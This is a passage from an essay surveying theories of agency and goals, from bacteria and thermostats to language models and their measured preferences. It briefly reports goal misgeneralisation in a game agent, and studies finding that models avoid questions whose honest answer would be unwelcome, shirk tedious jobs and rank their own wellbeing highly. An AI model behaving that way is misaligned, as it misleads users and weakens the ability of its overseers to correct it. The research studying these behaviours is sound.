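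For Bennett, then, an organism has a limited vocabulary, as a program does, and the organism's vocabulary comes from its body. But he sees an important difference in how they adapt. In later work, he describes systems as stacks of layers and argues that organisms adapt at every layer, from their cells upwards, whereas the lower layers of present AI systems stay fixed while they run. This covers much of what Jaeger and colleagues value in organisms, but on Bennett's account the difference is a matter of design, so engineers could reduce it.

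Bennett's definition of a task includes the correct responses, so the theory of weak rules explains how an agent meets a standard but not where the standard comes from. For organisms, Bennett and his co-authors turn to natural selection, which favours bodies that keep themselves stable and reproduce. This is reasonable, but it brings back the earlier question of whether selection gives a creature a standard of its own.

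López-Díaz and Gershenson start from Hofmeyr's cell and also try to keep both sides, calling their account "computationally enactivist". They let each process in the cell run, decay and recover at its own pace, then redescribe the whole as a network of probabilities. In an ordinary network of this kind, each part has a fixed probability of changing, given the earlier states of the parts it depends on. In theirs, the probabilities vary with the cell's surroundings, material and history.

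This is more realistic than Rosen's timeless equations. Whether it is computational depends on how the probabilities change. If López-Díaz and Gershenson can write a rule for the changes, a computer can follow it, and the cell still has a fixed description, only a larger one. If nobody can write the rule, the network describes a cell's past but gives a computer no instructions for the next step.

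### Finding Dracula's victims

The theory of relevance realization has also led to a working program, although Vervaeke, who helped to found the theory, is one of those who now deny that any algorithm could fully capture the process. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, use the theory to help language models answer questions about collections of documents that are too large to read at once. Their method, R3CON, works in three stages:

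1. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then reads every document again with the summaries of all the others in view, but without its own earlier summary of that document, which might mislead it.
2. The model designs a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and goes back to the documents to fill it in.
3. A version of the model that can write and run code searches the structure and produces the answer.

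Theologitis and colleagues illustrate the method with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The question is whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. In the ship's log, the captain writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. The model records an unnamed dead helmsman when it first reads the cutting, and identifies him as the captain on its second reading. It then designs a table of deaths, divided between the voyage and the stay, with columns for name, cause and evidence.

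R3CON found all 13 victims. The nine other systems in the comparison failed to account for the deaths on the ship. One of them dropped the deaths from its notes before it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board.

The researchers also tested R3CON on two standard sets of questions about large collections of documents, with another language model judging the answers. R3CON beat the best of the nine systems by 19.88 percentage points on CorpusQA and by 8.42 on Loong. Even with a much smaller model, of 9 billion parameters on CorpusQA and 4 billion on Loong, it beat all the systems that ran on a 35-billion-parameter model. With the 35-billion-parameter model, it also beat Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 on CorpusQA, at less than a third of the cost.

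These results count against a strong reading of the claim that programs cannot frame problems. Nobody told R3CON that the corpse mattered or that it should divide the deaths into two groups, and it changed its assessment of the cutting after reading something else. The results do not test whether the theory is right about organisms, since rereading documents in light of others could help a program even if the theory were wrong. The underlying model had also been trained on much human writing, which presumably included many examples of people sorting evidence.

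The question is still an input, and the program has no way to choose one question over another. Theologitis and colleagues define their problem as answering a given task from a given collection of documents, and every stage of the method refers to that task. If someone had asked what the sailors ate, the program would have had to look for different passages and design a different table.

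## Is the objective in the system or in the observer's description?

We naturally say that R3CON was trying to find Dracula's victims, and this description helps us predict that the program will look for corpses and not for recipes. We could also describe the program as a very long series of multiplications, without mentioning a goal. Perhaps having a goal just means that a system is easier to predict when somebody assumes it has that goal.

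Dennett, who told the story of the robots and the bomb, held roughly this view. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we use the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we rely on how a thing should work, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour.

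*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Physics explains a thrown stone's motion better than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches the heating on below 20 °C" and "it wants the room to be at 20 °C" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network with an enormous number of numerical weights. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of those weights, and it predicts the program's moves quite well.

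Dennett argues that goals are real patterns that anyone can discover, not a matter of taste. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss the fact that she could have ordered the same shares with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. The difficulty for this view is that descriptions with opposite goals can predict exactly the same behaviour.

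### The same choices, three explanations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means trying to infer a reward function from behaviour. As Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng noticed early on that a reward of zero at every step fits any behaviour. Any other constant reward does too, if the steps go on forever. With a reward of 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, every policy is worth 10 and is therefore optimal, whether it makes a robot clean the floor, recharge or drive into a wall.

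A researcher can exclude constant rewards by requiring that the observed behaviour earn more reward than the alternatives. Some ambiguity remains, but much of it is harmless or easy to remove. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices, and if a robot always drives to the hall, we can move the charger to find out whether the charger or the sunlight attracts it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no such experiment can remove. It arises because people do not always choose what is best for their goals. The paper therefore explains behaviour using a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of a person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

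Suppose a woman always drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for her usual drink | Reward for the other drink | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, whatever the rewards |

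All three explanations predict the same drinks. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her would not help either, because her answer is just more behaviour. A perverse planner would say that she likes tea in the morning if that was the answer she least wanted to give. But a friend who wants to please her needs to know which explanation is right. The friend should bring her tea in the morning if she is a good planner, and coffee if she is a perverse one. If she is following a fixed rule, it makes no difference which drink the friend brings.

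For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not tell us which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Given the policy, we need only a few more lines to write down any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

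A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than these, because it has to describe her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They recognise that someone could design a programming language that expresses the sensible account as a single symbol, but designing it would require already knowing the account.

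We could look inside the system for evidence that its behaviour doesn't provide. This would often expose the fixed rule, since a program that compares rewards is different from one that looks up the time of day. It helps less with the sign, because whether a number stands for something good or bad depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If a machine stores −1 for tea and picks the lowest number, an engineer would call the number a cost and say that the machine prefers tea. For the woman we have other evidence, such as whether she enjoys the tea, but to use it we have to assume something about how enjoyment relates to wanting.

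People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these from observation alone. This seems right, and it weakens the simplest version of Dennett's view, because predicting behaviour well is not enough to identify a single goal. There may still be a fact about what the woman wants, since the theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and of two explanations that predict the same behaviour, one may be true and the other false.

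### Agent or device?

Several researchers have tried to replace the observer's judgement with a definite test. Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* has a rule that takes it directly from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* has a goal and usually acts in the best way to achieve it. The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

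P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In their experiments, a triangle moves through a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, so with four possible moves there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. Some of the results were:

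| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 270 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a system that simply reacted to walls would be unlikely to get there.

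The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If the observer assumes that agents can change their goals, the triangle was almost certainly an agent, but if each agent must keep a single goal throughout, the device explanation fits better. The triangle also counted as a device when it followed the walls, but the list of goals did not include "avoid walls", so the comparison left out agents with that goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. Their method specifies how to weigh the two explanations, but the person using it has to supply the goals.

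### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

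0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and its chance if it chooses left is 0.30. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left passes the test.

The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.

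If a thermostat's heater were replaced with a cooling machine, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing after training.

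This test is a good way to show how much of a simple system's apparent purpose comes from its maker, but it also treats some living things like thermostats. *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals it cannot digest, and a single cell cannot redesign its receptors, although its descendants may evolve different ones. The simulated bacteria that steered by their metabolism do better, since they left a food source when they could no longer digest it. Ashby's homeostat also passes, because it found new wiring after he reversed a connection. But Ashby chose the limits it worked to stay within, so adapting is not enough to make a goal the system's own.

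The test does not fully solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. It rules out a mouse that goes right whatever happens. But if we include all the mouse's adaptations in its policy, a perverse planner that hates cheese fits that larger policy too. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents choose what is best for them, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

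### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton's test has only two results, agent or not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much it helps to predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal. Their model of a goal-seeker makes better choices more often than worse ones, and the researcher adjusts its reliability until it predicts the system as well as possible. The score is the improvement over random guessing:

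score = average of ln(model's probability for the choice made) − ln(1 / number of options)

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives this choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

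| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. They add that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. That would be sensible, but somebody would still have to decide which outcome counts as success.

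If the thermostat always switches correctly, it gets the highest possible score for keeping the room near its setting. If we then connect it to the cooling machine, it always makes the wrong choice but keeps the same score, even though Kenton and colleagues concluded from this same change that it was not an agent.

When the researcher does not know the goal, the method searches a chosen set of goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the set includes goals such as "do exactly this in this situation", any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score. A useful measurement therefore has to limit the set to outcomes that somebody considers worth asking about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

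### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every test for agency needs such choices. They start from conditions for agency taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on what they call a *reference frame*.

- *Boundary*: when a person uses a stick to feel the way, the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings. In a learning program, we could include the whole neural network in the agent or only its last few layers.
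- *Source of action*: Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent with one choice of causal variables and none with another.
- *Goal*: a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C. Something has to rule out such goals as trivial.
- *Adaptation*: a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense. In another it is a fixed rule, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

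The last of these choices affects Kenton's test. Suppose a manufacturer gives the thermostat a part that detects when heating makes the room colder and then reverses the switch. The thermostat adapts if we say that this part changes its rule, but not if we treat what the part detects as one more input to a rule that stays the same.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, for later work. They argue convincingly that choices are needed, but it does not follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they also claim. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the track or to another train, but once we have chosen, the speed is not up to us, and physicists know how to convert one answer into the other. Nobody yet has rules for converting between frames for agency. Some frames may also be better than others. Abel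 and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, which would bring us back to Dennett's view.

### Turning any reward into a goal

A reward and a goal seem quite different. Someone can reach a goal and stop, whereas more reward is always better. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, show that one can nevertheless rewrite a reward in terms of a hidden, or *latent*, goal. They call the method *latent goal analysis*. It expresses the reward for taking action a in situation c as

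r(c, a) = −|h(c) − f(a)|² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

The function h maps the situation to a goal, and f maps the action to a description of its outcome. The first term is highest when the outcome matches the goal. The other two are residual terms, one depending only on the situation and the other only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that, with suitable ways of describing situations and actions, this form can approximate any continuous reward as closely as we like. They also show that there are infinitely many ways to do this.

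Suppose a lemonade stall earns £2 an hour for every degree above 20 °C. If the day is c degrees warmer than that and the seller works for a hours, the stall earns 2ca. Two ways to rewrite this are:

2ca = −(c − a)² + c² + a²

2ca = −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4

At 23 °C, c is 3. In the first version the seller aims to work exactly 3 hours, and in the second exactly 12. Both give the right earnings for any number of hours. On a 5-hour day, the first gives −4 + 9 + 25 = £30 and the second gives −12.25 + 36 + 6.25 = £30. But a seller who wants money is trying to stay open as long as possible, and neither version describes that.

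Rolf and Asada choose the version with the smallest leftovers, which is the goal of 3 hours. They say that general improvement, such as increasing reward, is not a goal in their narrow sense, because there is no definite point at which anyone achieves it. Yet their method finds a goal here. The proof therefore shows that we can always describe a system as having a goal, and we need some other reason to think that it really has one.

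One of their experiments suggests what such a reason could be. They rewarded a simulated robot arm with three joints for seeing visually striking things. The reward was not defined in terms of reaching, but it was highest when the arm's hand and an object were close together in view. From these rewards, the program learned to extract the object's position as its goal and the hand's position as the outcome of its action. It then used the goal to choose movements, and eventually the hand touched the object every time.

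This goal is in the system, and not only in an observer's description, in the sense that the program computes it and uses it to move the arm. If we altered the stored position, the hand would presumably go somewhere else. By contrast, nothing in the lemonade seller's head needs to correspond to "3 hours". Rolf and Asada leave open whether the robot's goals are its *own*, and a designer did choose the reward for striking sights.

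The observer can also be the system itself. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that starts with no notion of its goals, observes its own actions and infers what it might be trying to achieve. It then works out which of its actions contributed to that result. Botelho and colleagues think this gives events a meaning for the program, though without any feeling. But the program faces the same ambiguity as any other observer of its behaviour. Its interpretation can affect its later behaviour if it acts on the goal it has inferred, much as a boy who decides that he is the brave one in his family may start to behave bravely.

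### A bacterium with no one watching

Theorists who base norms on organisation deny that an objective must be either a useful description or a stored goal. Bacteria lived for billions of years before anyone could take a stance towards them. A cell that ran out of food stopped rebuilding its parts and fell apart, however anyone later described it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living things as agents but allows any goal for any agent. On the organisational view, this is too permissive because a bacterium's needs limit what can count as its success.

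The argument depends on what a bacterium's rules help to maintain. Botelho and colleagues reply that a bacterium just follows rules, as a computer program does, which is true but does not answer the argument.

The choice of boundary is a harder problem, because Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality does not leave it to an observer. Closure of constraints makes this condition partly testable, since an experiment can show which parts produce which others. For example, the left half of a bacterium and a nearby grain of sand do not form a system that maintains itself, however an observer describes them. Most of the other boundaries an observer could draw fail for the same reason.

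Organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another, does not always pick out a single boundary for the system. Many bacteria release enzymes that digest food outside the cell. The cell makes these enzymes and depends on them, so they seem to belong to the closed organisation even though they lie beyond the membrane. In a dense colony, neighbouring cells use one another's enzymes, so the colony may maintain itself as well. The boundary also depends on the timescale, because over a few seconds the cell hardly needs to replace anything.

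Different boundaries can also give opposite norms, as with the bee and its colony. Some bacteria infected by a virus destroy themselves before it can multiply, which protects their neighbours.

The organisational reply therefore still depends on a choice of boundary, but this is less of a problem than it first appears. A mountain and the range it belongs to have different lengths, and choosing which to measure does not create either length. Similarly, a biologist can choose to study the cell or the colony and then discover what it needs. Abel and colleagues allow that a boundary may only select which system we are asking about, and they do not rest their case on the choice of boundary alone.

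Their question about goals is more serious. The bacterium's behaviour cannot rule out that it wants to fall apart and always chooses badly, but its organisation gives us a reason to reject that description. Rebuilding the cell helps explain why its enzymes are there, while falling apart does not. This argument assumes that what keeps a part in existence bears on what counts as success, but the facts it relies on are the same for every observer.

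We also can't learn much of what we usually want to know about people from how their bodies maintain themselves. The woman would survive on either drink, so to conclude that she likes tea in the morning, we still have to assume that people mostly choose what they like.

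## Do present AI systems have tasks of their own?

A language model does not rebuild its own parts, so we cannot infer a standard of success from its organisation as we can with a bacterium. Yet it can choose one job over another, break a job into steps and start a project that nobody has assigned. Theorists who hold that tasks are given, learned or constituted therefore disagree with one another more about language models than about thermostats.

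### Four sources of a model's task

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. In an example from *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), a model continues "A cat is" with "an animal" 90 per cent of the time and "cute" 10 per cent. After training a model to predict tokens, companies usually adjust it so that people rate its answers highly, and many also reward it for solving problems correctly. To build an *agent*, engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser and let it act repeatedly, giving it the result of each action before it chooses the next.

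Such a system's task could come from four places:

- The *training objective* is the quantity that training improves. In the first stage this is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model above has a loss of 0.11 if the text continues with "an animal" and 2.30 if it continues with "cute".
- The *prompt* is the text that people give the finished model. For example, researchers told Coscientist, a system that can run chemistry experiments, to perform a Suzuki reaction.
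- *Derived subgoals* are steps that the system works out for itself. Coscientist searched the web for the best conditions for the reaction, which the request had not mentioned.
- *Dispositions left by training* are tendencies that the model brings to every prompt, such as refusing dangerous requests.

A trained model can pursue something other than its training objective. The objective shapes the model during training, but usually nothing calculates the loss once the model is in use. This is roughly how natural selection, which favours reproduction, produced birds that look for berries. In a well-known case published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and when they moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. If tasks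 are given, the agent failed, because its designers had set it the task of getting the coin. If tasks can be learned, it may have succeeded at an objective its designers never intended. If an agent's organisation constitutes its tasks, missing the coin or the end of the level would not be a failure for the agent, since its existence did not depend on reaching either.

### Is predicting the next token a goal?

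Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, thinks language models have no goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he calls having a goal the essence of intelligence. Patel suggests that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replies that this is "not a substantive goal" because predicting tokens does not influence them. He adds that a model in conversation has no standard for the right thing to say and does not change when a person's reply is unexpected.

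His reply works for the first stage of training, in which the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it. But a finished model writes tokens that other people read, and if it has a browser, it can use them to order a book. His point about unexpected replies concerns learning, and a system can have a goal without learning, just as a person who can no longer form new memories can still want to eat.

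Patel also points out that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and says that it is "in some way given that goal". The rewards in Sutton's own framework are usually given too, so his argument allows a task that comes from a prompt or from a reward for correct proofs, although it rules out prediction as the model's task.

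Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The online discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the reply that the goals need not be the agent's own, since we can easily imagine an intelligent servant. That seems right about intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether present AI systems have goals of their own.

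### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models have goals of their own. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues had earlier applied to living things:

- *Individuality*: ChatGPT does not produce or maintain itself. It is also unclear what "itself" would be, because the hardware runs in the same way whatever it is calculating.
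- *Normativity*: people chose the loss function, and ChatGPT does not fall apart if it answers badly.
- *Asymmetry*: ChatGPT responds only when somebody prompts it. It meets this condition in part, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input, and an agent with tools and memory can steer itself further in this way.

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. A road atlas similarly reflects where travellers want to go but has no destination of its own.

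Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look. This part of their evidence is now dated, because Patel describes models that stop halfway through a mathematics problem, reject their approach and start again. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that training on worked reasoning has only given these models more of the structure of purpose. That answer is consistent, but it means no improvement in a model's problem solving could change their verdict.

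A change in what the system needs might give it tasks of its own. If an agent had to earn money online to pay for its server, and its owner deleted it when the money ran out, it would have something to protect, like the thermostat in a freezing shed, but it still wouldn't make its own parts. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits can sustain itself and set norms above the level of metabolism. An agent whose notes from one day shape what it does the next might have a simple network of this kind. But a worn path across a lawn also sustains itself, so they would need to say how the agent's notes differ from the path.

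Language models can more easily qualify as having norms under the account that bases norms on ancestry. Training strengthens some connections in a network and weakens others according to their effects, and Garson counts a similar process in brains as selection. On that view, part of a model could have the function of adding numbers and could malfunction when it adds them wrongly, even if the model has nothing at stake.

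### Purposes that develop along the way

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that an agent can start with goals that somebody else set. They say every autonomous system needs a goal to set it in motion, which may come from a programmer or, metaphorically, from nature. In their view, agents are distinctive because they develop new goals while pursuing the ones they were given. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from others to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open every object it finds. Similarly, some octopuses that hunt with fish may start seeking out fish as hunting partners.

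On this account, an agent's actions and goals depend on what it has learned and done as an individual, the ways it can act, and its surroundings. Its actions then change all three. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that current language models were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. But they thought the characters in a small virtual town, created by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023, might be agents. A language model controlled the characters. Each started with a paragraph about its job and relationships, then stored memories, made plans and talked to the others.

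The two accounts give opposite verdicts on some cases:

| | Barandiaran and Almendros | van Lier and Muñoz-Gil |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Agent: it maintains itself and regulates its surroundings' effects on it | Not an agent: it responds as its species does, not from individual experience |
| Chat model | Not an agent: its norms come from outside | Not yet an agent: people prescribe what it learns |
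| Character in the virtual town | Not an agent: memory and planning do not give it norms of its own | Agent, at least inside the simulation |

Park and colleagues themselves compared their characters to animated Disney figures and did not claim that they had genuine agency.

It is hard for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil to say when a goal is new. Coscientist searched the web only as a means to the reaction it had been told to perform. The monkey's goal seems newer if the monkey keeps cracking objects that it knows contain no food. But Pei Wang's alienated goals also outlast their original purpose, and he still traced them back to their parent goals. Still, the monkey's history at least explains why this monkey cracks things and another does not, which its inherited hunger cannot explain.

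### Are a model's preferences consistent?

If training leaves a model with objectives, they should show up as consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, in both orders, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

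P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the difference into a probability. For example, if x's average utility is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

A simple test of consistency is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

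Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in each country with the formula

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 1 for both countries, this only requires b to be 2.3 higher for Japan.

Later work questions how informative such numbers are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) let a model answer on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, and the model's scores for different countries became more uniform. Without the neutral option, the ranking of countries returned. A forced choice cannot by itself show that the chooser cares which option it picks, since somebody who has to choose between two identical teaspoons will also pick one.

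Models' choices also depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They sometimes asked the question alone and sometimes made the choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes held across contexts, but rankings within categories changed, and the exchange rates between outcomes typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. Exchange rates are a very sensitive measure: with a equal to 1, a change of only 0.9 in the gap between the two values of b produces a shift of that size. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context when comparing countries.

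Wording alone can have a large effect on what a model chooses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 82 models on a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. Models chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time when the vote was described one way, and 68.8 per cent of the time when it was described in a logically equivalent way.

The models may have preferences despite these shifts. In Dietrich and List's theory, an agent with a fixed way of weighing properties can change its choices because different properties count in different situations. A model might attend to fairness when it writes a school essay and to excitement when it writes a video script. Trhlik and colleagues' results fit this idea, but nobody has yet shown that the shifts satisfy the theory's axioms.

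If tasks can be learned, the stable broad ordering is evidence that training gives models some objectives, though not precise ones. Someone who thinks tasks are given can reply that the experimenters supplied the options and the demand to choose. Neither result shows that anything is at stake for a model. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but a model can rank an outcome highly without needing it in order to exist.

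### Do the preferences motivate anything?

People often work for what they want, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices correctly 94.4 per cent of the time on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without being told which outcome had been offered.

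| What the prompts differed in | How often the judges chose the text written with the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for more effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause, or no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort helped in 25 of them, so the models had room to improve. A person can care about an outcome without working harder for it, as a good translator may work just as carefully for a charity she finds dull as for one she loves. But the result weakens the inference from a consistent ranking to a motive. The models did write worse when success would fund a harmful cause, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that companies had probably trained models to oppose.

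Someone who locates the task in the prompt would predict this null result, but not the results for harmful causes, which point to a learned disposition. The null result is also unsurprising on the constitutive account, but it doesn't strongly support that account, because a system with nothing at stake could still have a programmed tendency to work harder for what it ranked highly.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between two jobs and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, a model might choose whether to convert 40 or 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. In another, it might choose whether to write 40 or 80 crossword clues. When tedious and creative jobs required the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter job more often for tedious work than for creative work, and this difference tended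 to be larger in more capable models.

The models also chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated penalty was 310 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 per cent of the time. Nearly every model's favourites were "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write anything. Training could explain this preference by making the same kind of text likely in both situations.

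Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", since companies have no reason to want a model that avoids tedious work, and compare them to the private preferences of individual people. But training can produce a tendency that nobody intended, and the text that models learn from is full of people complaining about tedious work. Wang and colleagues had no access to models from before fine-tuning, so they could not test which stage of training was responsible. The lack of intent also does not settle whether the preferences are the model's own.

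The study is still better evidence for learned objectives than rankings of imaginary outcomes, because the models' dispositions determined which job they did. On the view that tasks are given, the models only chose among tasks that the experimenters wrote. A defender of constituted tasks would reply that a clerk who converts 80 temperatures uses time and energy she needs for other things, whereas nobody has shown that the longer job uses up anything the model needs.

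### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the menu. He gave six models a memory that lasted through the run and a way to message a human operator, and told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself that became the start of the next. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the 18 runs fell into three groups:

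| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a project | 7 | All three runs of GPT-5 and of o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Experimented on its own behaviour | 4 | Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Developed philosophical ideas about its own nature | 7 | All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 |

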